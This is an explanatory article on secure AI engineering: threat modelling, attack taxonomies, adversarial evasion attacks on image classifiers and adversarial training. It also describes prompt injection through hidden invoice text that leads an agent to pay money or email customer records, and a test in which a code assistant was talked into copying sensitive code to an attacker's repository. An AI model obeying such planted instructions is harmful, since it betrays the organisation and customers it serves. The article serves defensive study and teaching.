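# Secure AI Engineering: Protecting Machine-Learning Systems from Attack, from Design to Regulation

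## What secure AI engineering covers

Secure AI engineering is the practice of designing, building and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems that keep working as intended when someone tries to subvert them. It combines computer security with adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The work starts before a model is trained and continues until it is deleted. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets requirements for five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

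### Models, systems and agents

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a photograph into a fraud score, or a question into a paragraph of text. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and a large language model can have many billions of them. During training, an algorithm uses example data to adjust the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The weights then usually stay fixed while the organisation applies the model to new inputs, a stage called inference. An attacker can corrupt the training data, which changes the function, or supply a deceptive input during inference, which exploits what the function already does.

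An AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the distinction between model and system matters legally, because rules such as the EU's AI Act seek to place different obligations on the providers of each. The paper also notes that "model" originally meant a representation of something in the outside world, and that it is hard to say what a modern language model represents. For security purposes, it is mostly enough to know that a system can take actions, such as sending money, that a file of weights on a disk cannot.

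Predictive models estimate something about a given case, such as whether a claim is fraudulent. Language models produce text one fragment at a time by computing which fragment is likely to come next. An agent is an AI system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. When the model outputs a command, such as a database search, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission reasons that the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems already apply, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, since it usually has some form of interface, count as an AI system.

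### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, 50 of them from attackers. An image classifier scores the photos in each claim for fraud. A language-model agent reads emails and attachments, looks up customer records, sends email and pays up to €500 without approval. The insurer built the agent on a model from a public repository. The model is open-weight, which means anyone may download its weights.

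The share of claims that are hostile matters as much as what the system is permitted to do. There are 199 honest claims for every hostile one, so a security control that delays or rejects claims will mostly affect honest customers unless it is very precise. But if each of the 50 hostile claims resulted in one payment at the limit, the insurer would lose €25,000 a month without any employee approving the payments.

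ETSI divides responsibility for preventing that among three roles. The developer creates or adapts a model or system, the system operator deploys and maintains it, and the data custodian controls permissions on the data and looks after its integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles. The insurer is both developer and system operator of its agent, because it adapted a downloaded model into a working system and now runs it. Its data custodian is whichever department decides who may read or change customer records. The group that trained the open-weight model is also a developer, and its training data had other custodians, unknown to the insurer.

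That last relationship is the weak one. ETSI expects developers to supply security updates where possible and to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, but it accepts that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. An insurer that downloaded its model from a repository may have no contract with the people who trained it and nobody to call when something goes wrong, so it has to do more of the checking itself.

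### Three properties an attacker can break

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can learn a piece of information, integrity means nobody can alter data or behaviour without authority, and availability means authorised users get the service when they need it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines an AI system as secure if it preserves these properties against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Any of the three can fail in either of the insurer's models.

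| Property | Failure in the image classifier | Failure in the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Repeated queries reveal whether a particular customer's photos were in the training data | Text hidden in an attachment leads the agent to email one customer's records to another |
| Integrity | Small changes to a doctored photo turn a high fraud score into a low one | Text hidden in an invoice leads the agent to pay €500 that no policy covers |
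| Availability | Poisoned training data makes the classifier flag so many honest claims that staff stop using it | A flood of enormous attachments occupies the agent while genuine claims wait |

For a machine-learning system, integrity covers the model's outputs as well as its files. A common integrity check for ordinary software compares a file with a known good copy using a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI requires developers to publish such hashes for the model components they share. The check is useful, but it can't detect an attacker who obtains wrong scores from the insurer's classifier at will by choosing the photos, because this attack can leave every weight unchanged.

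Definitions of availability differ. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an availability breakdown as a disruption of timely and reliable access to the model. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) follows an older taxonomy, in which causing a mass of wrong classifications counts as an availability attack. Under that definition, a classifier can answer every request within milliseconds and still be unavailable because its answers are unreliable, which an operator who monitors only uptime would miss.

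### From spam filters to agents and weights

The field grew out of work on spam filters. In January 2004 John Graham-Cumming showed at an MIT conference that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and others described the weakness in linear classifiers, which in effect add up a score for each word, so enough harmless words can outweigh the suspicious ones. Marco Barreno and others set out a broad taxonomy of attacks in 2006. Many researchers still hoped that more complex models would resist attack, until Battista Biggio and others published gradient-based attacks in 2012 and 2013. In these, the attacker calculates how small changes to the data would affect the model's output or error, then makes the changes that do the most damage. From 2014 Christian Szegedy and others used such attacks on deep neural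 networks, which by then dominated image recognition.

Machine-learning systems outside the laboratory could be attacked without calculus. Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations, and Kakkad and colleagues recount that within 24 hours abusive users had taught it to post harmful messages. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that attacks on both inputs and training data occurred in practice.

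Language models then widened the subject. NIST's earlier taxonomy of attacks had concentrated on predictive AI, according to Cisco, which co-wrote the update. The new edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also deals with generative models; the OECD, summarising it, lists supply-chain attacks, hostile instructions in text and the security of agents among the additions. Model weights have meanwhile become something to guard in their own right, since whoever copies the file can run the model without its owner's restrictions. (The insurer's agent started from weights that are public anyway. Its classifier, if it learned from private claim files, is another matter.)

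For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about where the field should put its effort. In the ranking by importance, frameworks for what agents may do came third, hardware that isolates weights and other sensitive components while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights came eighth. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security testing and auditing, and they disclose that some recommendations could enlarge its market. Independent reviewers at RAND, the research organisation behind much of the work, saw that disclosure. The ranking is based on informed opinion and does not measure how often weights are stolen or agents hijacked.

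Organisations were slow to act on the research. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft and reported in their introduction that 25 of them, nearly nine in ten, lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Their detailed findings give a similar proportion, 22 of 25, because they exclude three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily. The sample contained no start-ups and leaned heavily towards security-sensitive fields, which are presumably better prepared than most. One security analyst told the interviewers that attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with malware and targeted phishing.

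That figure is now out of date, and the later ones measure different things. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations assessing the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which provides official UK statistics from fieldwork in late 2025, gives a much lower figure. Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, only 24% had security practices in place for its risks.

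Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. The Forum's 804 respondents were senior executives, academics and cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*. The British survey drew a representative sample that included small firms. Its figure also covers firms that were only considering AI and had little to secure yet. The British survey is the better guide to ordinary businesses, but neither survey shows whether the practices work.

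### Security and safety

AI security deals with intelligent attackers. In much public discussion, AI safety is the wider term because it includes harm from any cause. The *International AI Safety Report*, for example, covers malicious use. Lin and colleagues prefer to distinguish the two by intent, reserving "safety" for unintended harm.

Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender adds a checksum, a number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and recompute the checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

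Testing for accidents differs from testing for attacks in the same way. Suppose the insurer's classifier misjudges one photo in a thousand. If the errors are random, the insurer can estimate their cost and accept it. But an attacker will search for a photo the classifier misjudges and then use versions of it in all 50 claims, so the average error rate predicts very little.

When an attacker takes control of a self-driving car and the car crashes, a security failure causes a safety failure. But a medical system can resist every intrusion and still be unsafe if bias in its design or data makes its recommendations worse for some groups of patients. Encryption would not fix this.

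### A branch of cybersecurity or a discipline of its own

In ETSI's scope clause, AI security is "considered a subset of cybersecurity", and there are strong practical reasons to treat it that way. Many of ETSI's provisions would be familiar to anyone who has secured a payroll system: keep an inventory of assets, grant only the permissions a function needs, log what happens, and prepare a recovery plan. The insurer's €500 limit and the agent's access to customer records are decisions about access control, whatever kind of program is involved.

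Conventional practice has also produced results. In 2001 the CodeRed worm exploited an error in a single line of Microsoft's web-server code, and the company responded by developing the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices for building software. In a Microsoft paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues credit it with a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista. Microsoft was assessing its own process, and other things changed between the two products, but by 2020 more than a hundred organisations had adopted some form of it. The paper proposes amending the process for machine learning rather than replacing it.

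CodeRed supports the opposing argument equally well. Programmers could find the faulty line, correct it and distribute the fix. When the insurer's classifier gives a doctored photo a low fraud score, there may be no faulty line to find, because the score depends on all the weights together. Retraining on that photo may correct the one error but change the scores of thousands of honest claims, or a near copy of the photo may still get a low score. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and describes defects that stay hidden and are hard to trace to a root cause, particularly where a system keeps learning from data that its own decisions have influenced.

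The later steps of incident handling are also harder for AI systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) of the Microsoft paper lists what was missing at the time: ways to score the severity of a flaw in a learned model, scan for systems that share it, and show that a repaired model still performs as well as before. ETSI itself acknowledges much of this. It cites "distinct differences" between AI and traditional software, advises developers to test a major update as if it were a new model, and warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply controls.

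Cybersecurity teams have long dealt with employees who believe forged emails, a weakness that no patch can fix. Phishing reached 38% of UK businesses in the survey by DSIT and the Home Office, and the usual response is to filter incoming messages, train people and limit the damage that one deceived person can do. Defenders of ETSI's wording can fairly say that an agent deceived by an attachment calls for the same treatment. The comparison holds for containment but helps less with diagnosis and repair, where engineers need methods that conventional security never had to develop. The two positions therefore differ less on what an insurer should protect than on whether its existing security staff already know how to protect it.

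In the 2020 interviews, many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries had already been hardened against adversarial attack, as they would expect of other software from large companies. Some organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to deal with the problem. If an insurer made the same assumptions about a model from a public repository, neither the insurer nor the model's publisher would do the work of protecting it.

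## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A threat model is a written statement of what an organisation wants to protect, who may attack it, what those attackers know and what they can reach. Engineers write it before choosing security controls because every control costs money or gets in the way of honest users, and without a threat model they cannot tell which controls are worthwhile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* takes four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles for this work. The questions are what the team is building, what could go wrong, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough.

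### Six steps for the insurer

1. **List the assets.** The insurer has money its agent can pay out, customer records the agent can read, the classifier's weights and training photos, and the capacity to handle 10,000 claims a month. Its computing budget belongs on the list too. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to other software in under an hour. No attacker was involved, but someone who learned how to start such a loop could do it on purpose.

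2. **Mark where untrusted data enters.** Photos, emails and attachments come from strangers, and so did the downloaded model. Old claims are easier to overlook. If the insurer retrains its classifier on them, a photo that a fraudster submitted last year becomes training data.

3. **State each attacker's goal, knowledge and access.** A dishonest claimant wants a payment, can submit photos and documents, and learns only whether the insurer paid. A repair garage can send invoices under a name the insurer trusts. A contractor who labels old photos as honest or fraudulent can change the training data directly.

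4. **Trace each attack to a real harm.** A garage hides text in an invoice, the agent reads it and requests a payment, and the surrounding software transfers €500. The insurer could break this chain at any link. Sometimes a link is already weak: an attacker who wants to know whether a photo was in the training data would like to see the classifier's exact scores, and claimants never see them.

5. **Rank the risks** by how likely they are and how much damage they would do.

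6. **Decide which to accept.** A named manager should sign the decision and write down what would reopen it, such as giving the agent a new tool. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk in NIST's taxonomy of attacks, because it depends so much on the organisation and the use. The insurer might tolerate a few €40 frauds but not the emailing of one customer's medical records to another, and the law removes some of these choices altogether.

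Many teams use a checklist to work out what could go wrong. A well-known one is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. STRIDE still suits most of the insurer's software, but the fraudulent invoice fits it awkwardly. The garage sent a genuine email, nobody broke into anything, and the agent used a permission it had. Elevation of privilege comes closest, because the garage gained the agent's power to pay.

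Infosecurity Magazine also objects that STRIDE assumes software behaves the same way every time. A language model may follow the hidden text in one run and ignore it in the next, so the insurer can only estimate how often the attack works.

### How NIST sorts attacks

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) gives a more specific checklist for the third and fourth steps. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

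The types of system are predictive and generative, and the main stages are training and deployment. Attackers' goals correspond to the three security properties, although the paper uses "privacy" where most security specialists would use "confidentiality", and it counts the theft of a model's details as a breach of privacy. Attackers of generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

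Access means what the attacker can control or query, which could be the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or only the inputs to a finished system. In generative systems, the attacker may also control resources, meaning documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model and its training, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and uses the system as any customer would. Gray-box covers the range between them.

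| Attack on the insurer | Type | Stage | Goal | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant alters a photo to lower its fraud score | Predictive | Deployment | Integrity | Submits photos and sees the decision | Black-box |
| A contractor mislabels old photos | Predictive | Training | Integrity or availability | Controls some training labels | Gray-box |
| A garage hides instructions in an invoice | Generative | Deployment | Integrity | Controls a document the agent reads | Gray-box |
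| A customer persuades the agent to draft a forged medical letter | Generative | Deployment | Misuse | Sends messages to the agent | Gray-box |

The agent's attackers are in the gray-box range because the insurer chose an open-weight model. Anyone can download the same model and practise attacks on their own copy, although the insurer's instructions and tools remain hidden. If the insurer had chosen a model whose developer kept the weights private, most of those attackers would have been close to black-box.

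The access column also helps to rule attackers out. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature on predictive models that require control of both the training data and the inputs at deployment. A stranger can rarely control both, but a claimant can if their old photos are used for retraining.

The taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional attacks on the computers that run an AI system, so an insurer using only this list would overlook the risk of a stolen password to the claims database. It also focuses on widely studied attacks, which may not be the ones criminals use most.

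On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of a later edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, which concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". Comments close on 18 December 2026, and the 2025 edition is the safer source for definitions until NIST finalises the text. The insurer should still check its claims agent against the draft's index.

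### What MITRE ATLAS adds

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional computer networks, it is organised into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as getting in or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS suits the insurer's fourth step because an analyst can write out an attack as a sequence of techniques. If hidden text made the agent email customer records to an outsider, the last entry would be "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which MITRE added in September 2025.

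MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for the evidence behind each technique in ATLAS. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. A small security team can start with the realized techniques, though attackers may have used others in incidents MITRE hasn't heard about.

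The September 2025 release of MITRE ATLAS had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a MITRE project with industry helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. EC-Council, a security training body, gives an undated count of 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. If so, a threat model built on the September 2025 release would lack about a third of the current entries.

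Writing attacks out as sequences can also show where to intervene. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. A control at a chokepoint can stop several attacks. For the insurer, the payment tool is an obvious candidate because every theft through the agent has to use it.

The boundary between AI security and conventional security is also shifting. In October 2026, MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (*Updates*, 2026). An insurer now needs to consult both catalogues.

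### Where one stage ends and the next begins

A threat model must also show where in the system's lifecycle someone could stop each attack. Most lifecycle diagrams are divided by engineering task, such as collecting data, training, testing and deploying. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) argues that this puts the boundaries in the wrong places for security, because one stage can contain activities that different people could attack in different ways.

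Their model has 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. For each activity, they ask who could attack it, what is exposed and how an attacker would reach it. They start a new stage when a change in any of these materially alters the security concerns. They say existing frameworks do not clearly separate thirteen of the stages, including signing a model, distributing updates, controlling an agent's permissions and retiring a system.

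The rule treats users differently from outsiders. An outsider has to get past the insurer's perimeter or corrupt something before it arrives. Firewalls and passwords do little against a claimant, who is a legitimate user invited to send photos, so the insurer has to check the inputs and restrict what the agent may do with them.

Alignment, the paper's worked example, is a fair test of the claim. Suppose the insurer adapts its agent in two steps. First, claims handlers write good replies to sample emails and the model learns to imitate them, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning. Then contractors compare pairs of the agent's answers and pick the better one, and further training pushes the model towards that kind of answer. The second step is alignment in the paper's sense, but many diagrams put both steps in a single box marked "fine-tuning".

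A corrupt claims handler might write a sample reply that approves a payment without any documents, but a colleague who reads it can see what is wrong. A corrupt contractor who marks bad answers as better is harder to catch, because each mark looks like a matter of taste. The insurer would have to give several contractors the same pairs of answers and look for anyone who keeps disagreeing with the rest. The threat model therefore needs separate entries for sample replies and rankings. With a single entry and one control, "review the fine-tuning data", staff would probably read the sample replies and never examine the rankings.

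The criticism applies less well to NIST. Batzolis and colleagues fault its taxonomy for compressing everything before deployment into a single training phase. The taxonomy does classify attacks this way, but its diagram of a training pipeline shows supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling (training a second model to predict people's preferences) and reinforcement learning separately.

The boundary is also of little use to an organisation that does neither activity, so the right boundaries depend partly on who is drawing the diagram. If the insurer downloads a model that its publisher has already aligned, it cannot inspect the sample replies or the rankings, and a single entry for "model from outside" would work just as well.

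Batzolis and colleagues derived their stages from existing literature and describe their three example attacks as illustrations, not validation. They admit that the full scheme, which has 53 items including operations and governance, is a lot to absorb, and they suggest starting with the four layers. A small insurer would probably get most of the benefit by checking, for each box in its existing diagram, whether the same people could attack everything inside it.

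### How sophisticated real attackers are

Much research on adversarial machine learning assumes an attacker who computes gradients to find the most damaging changes, which normally requires the model's weights. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues argued that practical attackers use methods that take less effort. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they drew on collaboration between industry and academia and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients.

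Anderson also co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, which covers gradient-based attacks. This is consistent with the argument about gradients, which concerns only what attackers bother to do, because the taxonomy lists what they could do.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that watch network traffic for intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's weights, and it isn't designed to answer their test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't freely change one of them. The paper concludes that the most practical attack is a simple change made without knowledge of the model. It therefore argues against resource-intensive defences, which supports its own proposal for a lightweight one.

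Not having found attackers who use gradients is weak evidence that none exist. An investigator who recovers a doctored photo usually can't tell whether the fraudster calculated the changes or found them by chance. Attackers can also search methodically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps whichever works best and repeats. The study assumes this attacker and does not test one, but it does find that gradients are good for identifying which parts of a file matter, so an attacker without them would probably need more attempts. If those attempts go through the defender's own system, the defender has a chance to notice them.

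Recent incidents mostly support Apruzzese and his co-authors. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that prompt injection remains a primary way into companies' AI systems in its security tests, alongside wrong file permissions and poor access controls. Help Net Security describes one test in which a plausible story and a GitHub account were enough to extract sensitive code from an AI assistant that managed a company's code. The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it a password-like token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied the code there because GitHub was a site the company had approved.

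A counterargument is that automation is making sophisticated attacks easier too. In May 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group disclosed what it called the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal using a zero-day exploit that AI had developed. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and finding such a flaw has traditionally taken expertise.

Anthropic has broader evidence from a study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reproduces the findings. The least skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good indicator of skill. From the first six months to the second, the share of users whom Anthropic rated medium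 risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Preparation was still the most common use, with 67.3% using AI for tasks such as writing malware and only 6.5% using it to move through a network they had already entered.

Anthropic chose these cases because it had enough detail on them, and it rated the risk with its own scoring system. The techniques it counted come from ATT&CK, so the study covers attacks on computer networks and doesn't show anyone computing gradients against a fraud classifier. But it undermines the common argument that an attack can be ignored because few people have the skill to carry it out. Tools for gradient attacks are public, and a coding assistant can help a novice run them.

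Lack of access is a better reason for ranking an attack low. An assistant can write the attack program, but it can't supply the private weights of the insurer's classifier. The insurer should therefore deal first with hidden text in invoices and with crude photo tricks such as cropping or reusing old pictures. Gradient attacks on the agent come next, since its weights are public. Gradient attacks on the classifier can stay near the bottom unless its weights leak or an attacker builds a good enough copy.

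### The insurer's expected loss

Even a rough calculation is better for ranking than labels such as "high" and "medium". The expected loss is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the loss from each success. The insurer faces 50 attacks a month. If 20% succeed and each of those takes the full €500, it loses an average of 50 × 0.20 × €500 = €5,000 a month.

| Choice | Success rate | Payment limit | Expected monthly loss | Loss if all 50 attacks succeed |
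|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 20% | €500 | €5,000 | €25,000 |
| Detect more attacks | 5% | €500 | €1,250 | €25,000 |
| Lower the limit | 20% | €100 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Do both | 5% | €100 | €250 | €5,000 |

Better detection and a lower limit have almost the same expected loss, but they differ in the last column. The 5% is an estimate based on attacks the insurer has tried or seen, and a new kind of attack could suddenly invalidate it. Ordinary software enforces the €100 limit even when someone has completely fooled the model. With this limit, even if every attack succeeded, the insurer would lose no more than it now expects to lose in an average month.

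The table leaves out the cost of the extra staff time that the lower limit requires. Employees would have to approve honest claims between €100 and €500, which the agent now pays by itself. If each approval costs €5 in staff time, the €4,000 saved pays for 800 approvals. The insurer receives 9,950 honest claims a month, so if more than about 8% fall in that range, the approvals cost more than the fraud they prevent.

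The calculation also assumes that attackers don't adapt. A fraudster who faces a €100 limit can split one claim into five. If all 50 do this, the insurer faces 250 attacks, 20% succeed at €100 each, and the loss is back to €5,000. A monthly limit for each customer would prevent this unless the fraudsters opened more accounts. Attackers can also retry after a refusal, so a 5% success rate per attempt can become a much higher rate per attacker. More than 50 fraudsters may also try if they hear that the insurer is an easy target.

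The average loss doesn't show how much losses vary from month to month. If a hidden instruction works either in every invoice or in none, and the chance that it works is 20%, the expected monthly loss is still €5,000. But the insurer loses nothing in most months and €25,000 in the others.

The calculation covers only payments. An attacker could use the same hidden text to instruct the agent to email out customer records, which a payment limit would not prevent. The insurer needs a separate estimate for that harm, based on how many records the agent can read and where it can send them.

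## Defending models against altered inputs

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Suppose a claimant photographs an undamaged car and edits in a dent, and the insurer's classifier gives the photo a high fraud score. The claimant then changes thousands of pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, and the score falls below the level at which the insurer investigates.

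### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.1, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight and increases every feature that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.001 on average, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the insurer investigates photos that score above zero, a photo that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4 and avoids investigation.

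Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.1 in size, random changes would typically move the score by only about 0.03. A classifier can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail completely under attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this effect grows with the number of features, even if each feature changes no more than before. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has 150,528 numbers. They tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, a change that is visible but leaves the digits readable.

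Deep networks aren't linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation applies to them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that a network's output is less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random direction, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

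*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. It examines the region containing all the images that a network confidently labels "cat", including images that look like noise to people. For small pictures made of 3,072 numbers, this region extends in about 3,060 independent directions, while natural images of any one class vary in only about 20. The "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space that almost any picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions resisted attacks better. This is only a correlation, but it suggests why a classifier corrected on one doctored photo can still be fooled by so many others.

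### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker who has the weights can calculate which way to change each pixel. The one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original photo as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered photo, y is the correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function replaces each rate with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The attack budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. For the insurer's doctored photo, y is "fraudulent", so raising the loss moves the model's answer towards "honest".

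One step is a crude method because the gradient changes as the photo changes. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The photo after t steps is xᵗ, and α is the size of each step. If a pixel value has moved too far, the projection Π resets it to the nearest permitted value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. A pixel that starts at 100 and rises at every step would reach 110 after five steps, but the projection holds it at 108.

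Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This made the method a natural choice for both testing and training, although their experiments could not rule out rare, more damaging changes that a gradient-based search would miss.

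### Attacks without the weights

An attacker without gradients can still search by trial and error, and the search is quick if the model returns scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports results for a strong attack of this kind on an undefended network that classifies small images. When the attack could change only ten pixels, it succeeded 99.07% of the time, with successful attempts averaging about 98 queries. With 30 pixels, it always succeeded, averaging about 22 queries. As a defence, the paper proposes scaling the model's raw scores by a random amount so that the attacker can't easily tell which changes helped.

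The insurer already has a simpler defence, because claimants see only its decision. Each attempt reveals less and requires a new claim, and a customer who submitted 98 claims would attract attention. But the insurer would lose this protection if its app told people immediately whether a photo was acceptable, because a fraudster could then try hundreds of versions before filing a claim.

Attackers can also use a transfer attack, in which they compute the changes on a substitute model they control and submit the altered input to the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with two networks that read handwritten digits, one of them hardened against attack. The ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images made by attacking it directly and 40.9% of those made using the hardened network. Transfer attacks were also less effective against a hardened network tested by Mądry and colleagues,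 which correctly classified 64% of small colour photos under transfer attacks and 46% under direct attack.

Secret weights therefore help, but they don't stop every attack. Their value depends on how the insurer built its classifier. A fraudster would struggle to make a good substitute for a model trained from scratch on private claim photos, but if the insurer slightly adjusted a public image network, the fraudster could start from the same network.

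A physical attack changes the photographed scene instead of the image file. A fraudster might print a pattern, stick it to a bumper and photograph the car. The pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, so an attacker usually searches for one that raises the average loss over many simulated views. The sticker can be obvious, since it only has to make the classifier give a wrong output.

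A defence against faint changes across a whole picture may not protect against large changes to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked a network hardened against small per-pixel changes. When the attack could change 50 pixels by any amount, about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 picture, accuracy fell to 6.7%. The attack can scatter those pixels and needs exact control of each one, so it is easier to carry out by editing an image file than by putting a sticker on an object.

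Attackers can also succeed with cruder changes that require no knowledge of the model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports average success rates of about 45% for geometric masks over images, 23% for inserted objects and 8% for random noise. These were digital edits to test images, but they resemble what a claimant could do with tape or an object placed in front of a car.

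For now, the insurer's claimants don't need stickers because they upload files, which they can edit freely. Requiring live photos taken through the insurer's own app would make pixel-level editing much harder, but some attackers would then use stickers or photograph a doctored picture on a screen.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes a model practise on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a minimisation over a maximisation:

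min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The change to the photo is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those within the budget ε. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging permitted change. E is the average over photos and their labels, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights θ that make the average damage as small as possible. In practice, the training program attacks each batch of photos with projected gradient descent, adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the altered photos, and repeats with new attacks against the adjusted model.

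Training on random noise protects a model much less than adversarial training does. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on random noise, attacks still succeeded 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the noise. With adversarial training, attacks succeeded 17.9% of the time.

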